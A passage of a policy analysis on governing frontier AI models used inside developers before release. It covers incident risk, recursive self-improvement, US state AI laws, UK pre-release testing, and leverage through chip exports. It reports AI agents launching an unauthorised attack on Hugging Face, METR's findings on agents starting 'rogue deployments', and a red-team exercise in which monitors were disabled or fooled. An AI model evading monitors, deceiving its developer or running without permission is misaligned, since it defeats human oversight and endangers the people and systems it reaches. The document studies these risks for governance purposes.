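A model has many more chances to go wrong after release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M's agents work 100,000 hours a day inside the company for the 167 days between 1 June and the EU release, and that customers run them for 10 million hours a day over the following year. That is 16.7 million internal hours and 3.65 billion customer hours, so an internal hour would have to be about 220 times as dangerous as a customer hour for the two periods to carry equal risk.

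That ratio could be right for loss of control, because an agent that can edit training code and start experiments has far more opportunity to cause harm than one that summarises emails. Most customer hours may carry almost no risk of this kind. But customers also connect agents to hospitals, banks and other systems that the developer never tested. Also, if the developer publishes M's weights, nobody can switch off every copy.

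The comparison is much easier for misuse. Fraudsters and hackers can do little with M until they have access to it, so nearly all harm from misuse comes after release, apart from cases of theft or dishonest employees. A government with a limited budget could reasonably start with misuse after release.

The short lead also strengthens the case for product rules. A flaw that causes an accident in June will often still be in M when the developer sells it in November, and will then be on many more computers, unless somebody fixes it. Testing before sale would catch some of these flaws, and Kwon and Casper note that companies often make improvements once problems in released systems become visible. Internal use doesn't bring that public scrutiny. But even a short lead leaves time for an accident, as the Hugging Face attack took three days at most.

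Internal use can also make release safer. OpenAI's tests had missed the long-running model's behaviour, and the company discovered it only because staff were using the model in a limited, monitored way. It then turned the failures into new tests. A ban on all internal use until testing is complete could prevent developers from learning which tests they need. But OpenAI also says, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

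Developers still rate the present risk as low. In April, Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for previous models. In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios links the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating but raised it to allow for uncertainty. Both accounts could be true if the incidents made Anthropic less sure of its arguments without refuting them.

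A company has reasons to understate its own risk. Mythos 5 carried out one check on Anthropic's August report in 24 minutes, and its review began by disclosing a conflict of interest. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the August report covers events only up to 15 July, a month before publication. Anthropic also said it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in capability.

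METR's findings give the low ratings some independent support. In May it concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The Hugging Face attack came two months after the report. OpenAI had authorised the test but not the attack, so the case resembles a rogue deployment but doesn't quite match the definition. The attack doesn't refute METR's conclusion about hiding a large deployment, because METR assumed that the company was already investigating.

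Release probably accounts for most of the total harm from frontier models, because it brings in misuse and many more users. For loss of control alone, the evidence isn't strong enough to say confidently whether more risk arises before or after release. The best-known incidents of 2026 began inside developers, but developers watch their own tests more closely than they can watch every customer. A count of disclosed incidents may therefore overstate the internal share, though it may also understate it if developers have failed to notice some internal incidents.

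### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Some of the strongest fears about internal use concern a feedback loop in which models build better models ever faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out whether this loop has begun. They ask when AI progress would accelerate even if the developer added no more people or chips.

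Their baseline model has two loops. In the first, past discoveries affect how hard new ones are to make, and in most industries ideas become harder to find. In the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find still better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

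(effect of past progress on new progress) + (effect of capability on new progress × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

If the sum is below 1, the growth rate falls as algorithms improve, and progress slows unless the developer adds people or computing power.

The paper roughly estimates that a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of model performance, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% since coding agents appeared.

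Suppose, for illustration, that the first loop contributes 0.4. The core loop would then have to contribute 0.6 to reach the threshold of 1. With a return of 9% instead of 15%, it would contribute only about 0.36, for a total of 0.76. If people and computing power were held constant, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would then fall by about 15% with each doubling of efficiency (2^(−0.24) ≈ 0.85).

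Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration tentative. The 9% figure depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and the return appears to be rising. They also describe several constraints, any of which could weaken the loop just as the models improve. Models may lack research taste, experiments may need more chips than the company has, and good training data may run short.

The result is a good reason to doubt that a runaway acceleration is already under way, but it has little bearing on the other routes to harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to improve themselves first, and a thief wouldn't need a stolen model to do so either. Real companies are also adding chips and staff, so capabilities can rise quickly without a self-sustaining loop.

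### What measurements would settle the matter

The most useful figures would be the rates of serious incidents and near misses per million agent-hours inside companies and among customers, using the same definition for both. In the example of M, release would carry more of the risk if the internal rate were well below 220 times the customer rate, and internal use would carry more if it were well above that. The data would need to separate tests from everyday work and include the agents' permissions and how long people took to notice each incident.

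The lead of internal models over public ones would be easier to measure. An outside tester could run the same tasks on a developer's best internal model and its best public model on the same day, and repeat this every few months. The developer would also report when staff first used each model, including models it never released. METR prefers regularly assessing a whole company to assessing a single model at its public release, and that approach would suit this purpose.

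On acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to disclose how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would be a much better test of the 9% estimate than engineers' own reports of their productivity.

Assessors cannot determine the risk of a rare catastrophe by counting incidents alone. If M's agents worked all 16.7 million internal hours without causing a catastrophe, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of hours) would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one per 5.6 million hours. A rate just below that would still mean almost three catastrophes, on average, over the same number of hours. Months without incidents are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low, and assessors also have to find out whether an agent could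 get away with something serious if it tried.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists how much of the risk arises before release among its main questions, along with whether training might suppress the evidence of worse misalignment. To investigate directly, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR inferred that such a plan would be very hard for current models to carry out, because they have to reason in readable text on hard tasks. In October 2026, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a colleague from Redwood Research, that found several new vulnerabilities.

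Such access also creates some risk, because every outside assessor is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

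## Home-country laws and negotiated access to unreleased models

METR can study unreleased models because their developers give it access. Normally, only a developer's home government can demand that access. An American court can order a Californian company to produce its files and can make its engineers testify under oath. This authority is broad enough that the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

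On this view, other countries waste effort when they try to regulate M from a distance, and would do better to press the home government for strong rules and a share of the information, or to bargain with the developer for access. Working through the home government helps only if that government regulates internal use, and in the United States mostly individual states have done so.

### What the American state laws require

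California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts such a training run, so the law would apply to M's developer from 4 January, even if M is never sold.

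The law covers "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The victims don't have to be Californian or even American, so the developer should also consider harm that M could cause abroad, for example to a hospital in Lyon.

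Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages these risks. The framework has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the protection of unreleased weights against theft. The company chooses its own policies on the required topics but must then follow them, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that promises little therefore has few commitments it could violate. The fine is also small. For the invented developer with €40 billion of yearly turnover, $1 million is less than fifteen minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

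The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. If M's developer sent a summary on 31 May and staff began using M the next day, the office might first read about that use at the end of August, a week before forty companies got the model.

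Incidents should reach the state faster. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other incidents count if they cause catastrophic-scale harm, or if a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

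The July attack on Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, so unless the agents' behaviour met the deception test, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report under SB 53. If M copied itself to an outside server and did no damage there, that could also fall outside the definition. Such near misses are among the most useful incidents for a foreign government to know about.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An engineer who happens to notice M doing something alarming may not belong to this group, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the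 person who used it a monthly update.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the act's first version was stronger than SB 53 in several ways. That version required yearly independent audits, protected whistleblowers and prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments signed in March 2026 removed all three provisions and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Later violations carry fines of up to $3 million.

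The final Act requires much the same frameworks and quarterly summaries as California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. The new office that receives the reports can also write further rules, a power California's agency lacks. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If all of M's users are in California in June, New York has no right to information about M.

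Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. It was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027 and also protects whistleblowers, but the yearly audits don't begin until 2028, after M's period of internal use has ended.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls in detail.

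This improves on a summary the developer writes about itself, but the audit mainly checks compliance with the law and with a framework the company wrote. M's developer could pass by following either a careful framework or a weak one, and a foreign official would have to read both documents to tell which.

### The White House accord and China's rules

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of its text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment and to make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". It also promises an internal team to check these controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator,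 and a board committee that receives the results.

The promises cover training, so in principle they apply to unreleased models, but they are voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same ideas. In June, Trump had also ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before public release.

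State law may give the accord a little legal force. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that publicly claimed to have the promised controls, knowing it didn't, could be fined for the false claim, though not for lacking the controls.

China's main rules cover services offered to the public. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company using its own M for research would have no duty under them until it launched a public service.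 The Chinese government has many other ways to control such a company, but these give foreigners no right to information about M.

### What a foreign government can obtain

Anyone can read the frameworks that developers publish under the three state laws. Information about a particular unreleased model is much harder to get.

| Rule | Who receives the non-public information | What a foreign government can obtain |
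|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly incident figures from 2027, if the state publishes them |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Possibly the reports and summaries, if the office agrees |
| Illinois SB 315 | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The audit report, with redactions |
| White House accord | The company's own board committee | Whatever the company chooses to share |
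| China's Interim Measures | The internet regulator | At most, basic details of registered services |

California law allows the state to share incident reports with its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government. The law doesn't mention foreign governments, and it exempts the reports from public-records requests. Illinois has a similar list of permitted recipients. To learn about an incident, the Australian government, for example, would have to ask the US government, which might not have the report and would have no duty to share it.

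New York's wording is looser. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the office send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, a phrase the Act's definitions don't explain. The legislators may have had only American agencies in mind, but the words could include a foreign regulator. The state's financial regulator is also used to dealing with foreign bank supervisors. A foreign government could ask with very little effort. Even if the office agreed, it could share only what it had received, and summaries don't include the test results behind them.

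A less obvious possibility is the rule in all three laws that a developer must report an imminent danger within 24 hours of discovering it. The report goes to an appropriate authority, "including any law enforcement agency or public safety agency with jurisdiction". The text doesn't require that authority to be American. If M were disrupting equipment in a French hospital, the French police would be a sensible choice. But the developer has to discover the danger first, and the hospital may have noticed it by then too.

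Employees are another possible source, but SB 53's special protection doesn't cover those who report to a foreign regulator. A safety researcher in San Francisco would be safer sending a report to California's attorney general before submitting it through the AI Office's whistleblower channel, but submitting it to the AI Office might still break a confidentiality agreement.

Federal law could also replace the state systems. Cooley reports that the White House is urging Congress to override state AI laws. Even if Congress does not, California can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, which may not require them to report to California at all. New York would still get copies of incident reports. A change in federal policy could therefore undermine any deal that a foreign government made with state officials.

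### Britain's access before release

Britain's AI Security Institute relies on developers' consent for access to their models. It has at times had better access than the EU, as with Mythos Preview, but it has no legal power to demand a model or delay a launch.

Developers lend the institute models that the public can't use, sometimes without the usual safeguards, and in return government specialists look for serious flaws at public expense. Publicity about the testing may also reassure customers. The British government gets an early view of what the models can do. SB 53 doesn't discourage this exchange, because lending a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it.

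The arrangement nearly broke down in September 2026. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The same day, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the American government wanted to examine the models first. The reason quoted was that "they're American companies".

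The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request for the hold, according to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A day later Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

The two reports are 16 days apart. If a hold of that length had begun on 1 August, when M's formal testing starts, British testers would have lost 16 of the 36 days before the limited release. The developer could still have launched on schedule, because British law did not make the launch depend on the tests. The US administration described its action as a request, but British access seems to have stopped anyway.

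Britain responded by promising the institute another £120 million on 24 October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic are also supporting a new British biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. (The article prints the amounts in euros, but its dollar conversion fits pounds.) Reid describes Britain's strategy as trying to be an "honest broker" in AI. That may be harder for a government that receives large gifts in kind from the companies it examines.

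The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported the results about two weeks after the release. The model solved the institute's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50 of computing. The testers had expected to use that test for several months. The version they tested lacked the public version's cyber safeguards. The Prime Minister received the findings before the public did.

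This is probably the best example of what access can do for a state that doesn't host the developer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that some business networks might now be at risk, and told organisations to disconnect any system that didn't need the internet. The government could give that advice without American permission, and the advice protects people whether an attack starts with a customer or inside the developer. But the warning concerns the model's skill at hacking, and is little help in judging whether an internal copy would start hacking on its own, which depends on the copy's permissions and how the company monitors it.

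The institute published unflattering findings, which also suggests that its dependence on the companies hasn't silenced it. OpenAI could reply that the findings show why it added stricter safeguards before release, so publication may have suited both sides.

### Embedded evaluators and early briefings

An evaluator embedded in a company for a long period might see how staff use a model every day, which a tester who receives the model for a few weeks cannot. Dario Amodei proposed this arrangement in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

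An embedded evaluator could be on site on 21 June, when M starts doing AI research. With sufficient access, the evaluator could see which versions lack safeguards, what permissions the agents have, and how long people take to notice when an agent misbehaves. METR's three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in monitoring that a test of the model alone would have missed.

The company gives up some secrecy and accepts a small extra risk of leaks in exchange for an outside opinion that people may trust more than its own. The evaluator gets information it couldn't get otherwise, though it may have to accept limits on what it publishes. The developer can end the evaluator's contract, whereas a nuclear plant can't end a government inspector's visit. The evaluator's main protection is that people would ask why it left, which works only if the contract lets it say that it left.

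A foreign government has no automatic role in such a contract, but it could ask for one when the developer wants something from it, such as a large public contract or permission to build a data centre. Even a clause requiring the evaluator to tell certain governments when its access is cut or when it finds an immediate danger would be useful, without exposing the developer's research.

Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their summer security incidents before announcing them to the public. The AI Office's enforcement powers had not yet started when the companies made these voluntary disclosures. The companies were able to explain themselves to a future enforcer, and the Commission got some time to prepare its questions.

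The briefings came before the public announcements but after the breaches. Anthropic's breaches began in April, so a briefing shortly before its July announcement could have come three months after the first breach. Officials learn from a briefing only about failures that have already happened and that the company noticed and chose to mention.

The Commission would lose less than Britain if this cooperation ended. It can now demand documents from both companies, though the process would be slower and the companies might be less candid. The British institute could test models only after release, like any other customer.

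### When the home government's interests differ

The strongest reason for working through the home government is its authority over the company, but it may not use that authority. Cooley notes that the California and New York laws concentrate on transparency and reporting. Neither law sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop using a model internally. The White House has asked developers for promises. So far, the EU's law carries the largest fines for a frontier developer, but the EU has much less power to enforce it inside an American laboratory.

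A home government may also have self-interested reasons to do less than other countries want. Suppose better containment would cost American developers €2 billion a year and prevent €5 billion of expected harm worldwide. If 30% of that harm would fall on Americans, the measure would prevent €1.5 billion of harm to them, which is less than it would cost. A government that considered only its own residents would reject it, even though it would leave the world €3 billion better off. That government would accept the measure only if the American share of the harm were above 40%.

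These figures are invented, and the real share might well be high enough. The United States has many of the hospitals, banks and software companies that an escaped model could damage, and Americans could be badly harmed by the worst accidents. Three states have passed laws on internal use without being forced to by a foreign government. American and foreign interests probably diverge most over moderate risks, where the harm is spread across many countries and a delay would let a rival catch up.

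The federal government has been fairly open about the second concern. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to make sure that America "continues to lead the World", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. The group must also report on the risks within 120 days, so it may recommend further measures. The September hold on British testing is a clearer sign of the problem. Britain is a close ally with a respected institute, but it still had to wait because the White House wanted to review the models first.

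Other countries could sometimes change the American government's decision by paying. In the example, they would gain €3.5 billion from better containment, while the American government would need only €0.5 billion more to have a reason to require it. One way to close that gap is to share the cost of testing, which Britain already does on a small scale by funding its institute. Payment works best if the developer makes firm commitments in return, such as a minimum testing period before each launch and a notice period before it withdraws access.

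Most countries can't negotiate the kind of access Britain has. A developer gains much less from the tenth government that asks to test a model than from a skilled institute backed by intelligence agencies, and every new tester increases the risk of theft. A small state would more realistically ask Britain to share what it learns. What the small state received would then depend on the developer's consent, the US government's tolerance and the terms of Britain's agreements with the companies.

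## Control over chips, equipment and data centres

A few non-leading states have more bargaining power than Britain's testers. Every frontier model runs on specialised chips, which American developers can't get without Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies. Some developers also use data centres abroad. Because M needs chips long before it has customers, a government that controls one of these inputs might be able to influence what a developer does with M in June.

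### Who controls what

American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips, but much of the manufacturing happens elsewhere. Manufacturing depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make the processors. It then joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips and comes mostly from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung.

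| Place | What it supplies | Main American alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | All EUV lithography machines | None |
| Japan | Silicon wafers, light-sensitive chemicals, production equipment | American equipment for some steps |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Micron, a smaller producer |
| Taiwan | Most fabrication of advanced AI chips | TSMC's plant in Arizona, Intel |
| Norway, the UAE and other hosts | Land, power and permits for data centres | Data centres in the United States |

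*The Closing Window* (2026) calls this concentration "a governance asset", because new chips are easier to track when they come from only a few places. But much of the work on chip controls assumes that the United States is one of the governments applying them. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the states controlling the chip supply could withhold the best chips from "compute havens". It would be much harder for other governments to use the supply chain to influence a company in California, perhaps against the US government's wishes.

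### Conditions on an export licence

Suppose that the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan want M's developer to meet safety conditions. They could proceed in four steps:

1. Each government requires a licence for exports of the relevant machines, memory or chips, even to allies.
2. The exporter gets its licence only if the buyer promises to supply nobody who rejects the conditions. Each later buyer makes the same promise.
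3. The developer, as the final user, signs an undertaking that covers every large model it trains or runs on the chips.
4. If the developer breaks the undertaking, the governments refuse licences for further supplies to it.

The Netherlands would have trouble with the first step because a general EU authorisation currently lets companies send most dual-use goods (civilian goods with possible military uses) to the United States without an individual licence. The EU would probably have to exclude lithography machines from this authorisation before Dutch officials could attach conditions to licences for exporting them there.

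The second step is awkward because the supply chain is long. ASML sells a machine to TSMC, which makes processors for Nvidia. A server company builds them into racks, a cloud company installs the racks, and M's developer rents them. The Dutch government deals directly only with ASML. Taiwan is much closer to the final user and could decide on each shipment of chips, whereas the Dutch government decides once on the export of a lithography machine, which then stays in use for many years.

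In the undertaking, the developer could promise to protect M's weights, log what its agents do, report escapes within 72 hours and admit outside evaluators. These duties would apply from 4 January whether or not the developer ever released M. The scheme would therefore fix two problems with a pure market-access rule, which takes effect only when a model is released and never covers one that stays unreleased.

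Checking compliance is the hardest part. American chip controls depend on officials being able to verify how a buyer uses the chips, notice when somebody diverts them through another country, and stop a banned buyer from renting equivalent computing power. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls themselves give officials none of these abilities.

Some researchers want to build the checks into the hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-chip governance mechanisms and inspections of chip factories among its options. Taiwan could inspect the factories on its own territory. However, *The Closing Window* says that mechanisms for distinguishing training from inference (running a finished model) need to advance beyond prototypes and be able to withstand attacks by states.

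Even a perfect mechanism of that kind would reveal little about M's internal use. The chips perform inference both when M plans an experiment for its developer and when it answers a customer. They don't record whether M has permission to change its successor's training code, so someone with access to the company's logs would have to check that. The most realistic inspector is probably an outside evaluator such as METR, which the developer would have to let in as a condition of getting chips.

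A developer could avoid the conditions by stockpiling chips before they took effect, renting from a cloud company that hadn't signed, buying through an intermediary, or turning to Micron for memory. A frontier developer needs so many chips that it would struggle to hide a new supplier for long, but it could easily hide a broken promise about M's permissions.

### The host state's own law

A state can regulate a data centre on its own territory directly, without relying on a chain of promises. It could require a permit for any site above a certain size and make safety duties part of the permit. Before using the site to train a large model or run one for its own research, a developer would have to notify the regulator and describe the model's safeguards and permissions. It would also have to keep logs. Inspectors could enter under the host's ordinary law and question local staff. If the developer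 refused to cooperate, the regulator could fine it or order the site's operator to cut the power.

Such a law could explicitly cover models running on local servers, which the AI Act does not do. But an EU member state might not be free to pass one, because the Act is meant to stop members from adding their own restrictions on AI. That limit doesn't apply to Britain or the United Arab Emirates.

Inspectors at the site could count chips and measure electricity use, but M's developer would probably encrypt its work and manage it from California. Local technicians may know very little about what M is doing. The most useful evidence would be in the developer's logs, which the regulator would need the power to demand as a condition of using the site.

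The developer could also easily avoid the host's control. It could keep M in California and use the foreign site only to serve customers. This would suit both sides if the host mainly wanted investment, but the host would then have no authority over internal use. If M was already running at the site, the developer could copy it to another data centre and keep using it there, provided it had spare chips.

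In his June interview, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht said developers might still want foreign sites because they are short of computing power for inference and might like to depend less on a single country. He thought a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build, and that a country able to offer a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years could ask for something in return. A host has the most bargaining power when few other sites are available. A developer that expected a host to impose strict rules later could decline to build there, or insist on a contract that limited new conditions.

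Some host countries have little bargaining power from the start. Leicht said the UAE struggled even to persuade Washington to allow chip exports for its data centres, so it couldn't ask for much more. In Norway, Microsoft took over a project after OpenAI partly withdrew. OpenAI also pulled back from its planned British project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Hosts can't assume that developers who would leave over energy prices would accept inspections of their internal research.

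### How long a cut-off takes to bind

Refusing to supply new chips doesn't switch off the old ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that AI chips typically last "only a few years", but the effect of a cut-off also depends on how old the developer's chips are when supplies stop. The following estimate rests on invented assumptions:

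- Each chip works for exactly four years.
- The developer's stock of chips has doubled every year. Of every 15 chips, eight are less than a year old, four are in their second year, two in their third and one in its fourth.
- All new supplies stop on 1 June, and the developer can't rent chips from anyone else.
- Without the cut-off, the stock would have kept doubling.

| Time since supplies stopped | Chips left, out of 15 | Share of the original stock | Share of the planned stock |
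|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 | 93% | 47% |
| 2 years | 12 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 years | 8 | 53% | 7% |
| 4 years | 0 | 0% | 0% |

On 15 November, when M goes on sale in the EU, the developer would still have about 97% of its chips. If M's research needed a tenth of the original stock and the developer gave it priority over customers, it could continue for nearly four years. A cut-off therefore can't stop a dangerous model that is already running.

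The result depends on how fast the developer has been growing. If it had bought the same number of chips every year, half of them would be gone after two years. A fast-growing developer can withstand the cut-off for longer because its chips are newer, but it also falls behind its plans much sooner. After a year, it would have less than half the computing power it had expected. The cut-off therefore threatens M's successors much more than M. If the developer believes it is in a race, it may accept quite burdensome conditions on M to avoid losing that growth.

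The effect also depends on which supply stops. The table describes a halt to finished chips. If South Korea withheld memory and the chipmakers had six months of stock, the whole timetable would be delayed by six months. If the Netherlands withheld new lithography machines, factories could keep using their old ones. If this only froze the developer's purchases at eight chips a year for every 15 it had at the start, its stock would still grow from 15 to 32 within three years.

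The Netherlands could act faster by halting spare parts and repairs for existing chipmaking machines. But chip factories serve many customers, so this would also reduce the supply of chips to companies that had done nothing wrong, including European ones.

A host state can act much faster than a supplier. If a tenth of the developer's chips were in one country, that country could cut them off in a day, whereas a halt to new supplies would take 15 months to remove as many. But if the developer used those chips only to serve customers, M's work in California would continue uninterrupted.

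### What the supplying states would risk

According to Brookings, the US Commerce Department's foreign direct product rules apply to some chipmaking equipment that companies make abroad with American technology. The United States can use such rules to block a sale to a third country. They don't oblige ASML to supply an American customer, so they wouldn't directly defeat a conditional licence. But they would weaken any Dutch threat to sell the machines to China instead, and Washington could also restrict the American parts that ASML needs.

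The United States could also withhold chips from the supplying states. A US framework from January 2025 capped the computing power that many countries, including some allies, could import. The US government later rescinded it, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the legal authority for it remains. Japan's Noetra project, which develops AI models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. If Japan put safety conditions on its chipmaking chemicals, the United States could put conditions on those chips.

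Washington could also act faster than the suppliers, because access to a model over the internet can end immediately, as it did under the June directive. The developer could run short of chips for M's successors in a long dispute, but European companies might lose their AI tools in the first week.

Retaliation need not involve AI. Leicht expects that if allies tried to build their own frontier model, the United States could respond with tariffs on unrelated goods, or by sharing less intelligence and giving less help with Ukraine. His example is a technology deal between Britain and the United States, in which American negotiators brought up food safety standards in December 2025. An attempt to restrict American developers could plausibly provoke the same kinds of retaliation.

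States that jointly attached safety conditions to chip exports could face friction with the United States. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. Under the draft, signatories can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones, which might cover a group of states that set such conditions. Reuters, which reported the draft in August, couldn't establish whether Washington would send it.

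The supplying states would also put their own industries at risk. Semiconductors made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports in 2024, so a halt to memory exports would hurt South Korea well before it hurt M's developer. Even a brief halt would lead customers to look for other suppliers, and Micron would want their orders. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop, warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before companies diversify away from it. ASML would be much harder to replace, but a Dutch embargo would give the American government a strong reason to fund a competitor.

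Acting together would spread the burden, but each member would have reasons to leave. South Korea needs partners because the American company Micron also makes memory chips. The Netherlands has a monopoly, so its threat would be effective without partners, but it would want them as protection against retaliation. However, the United States could offer any one member a good separate deal. Leicht thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea still feel fairly comfortable with their relationships with the United States, which would make such offers tempting.

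All of these objections are stronger against a demand that would slow a developer down than against one that is easy to meet. The American government might well fight a ban on using M for AI research. It would have less reason to start a trade dispute over a promise to report escaped models within 72 hours, though some officials might object to any foreign condition.

### Leicht's case for spending the leverage on access

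In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht argues that middle powers, roughly the larger non-leading states, should use their bargaining power for something other than putting pressure on American AI development. He thinks such pressure no longer works, because governments now watch AI policy closely and a developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask Washington for help. He also thinks it does harm, because it makes safety look like a foreign imposition in the United States and a sacrifice of the national interest everywhere else. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage" but says it would be "economically suicidal" to use it to halt AI development.

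He would use it to secure access to frontier AI. If the best models give companies and armies an advantage, countries without them could become poorer and less safe than their rivals. Leicht and Ball say in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. They first need reliable access to the models.

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* (February 2026) divides the danger of relying on imported AI into three levels: a supplier may raise its prices, ration its services or cut a country off. Countries can't stockpile AI services as they stockpile oil, so the paper recommends contracts with several suppliers, some secure domestic data centres, and a weaker model from a close ally as a fallback.

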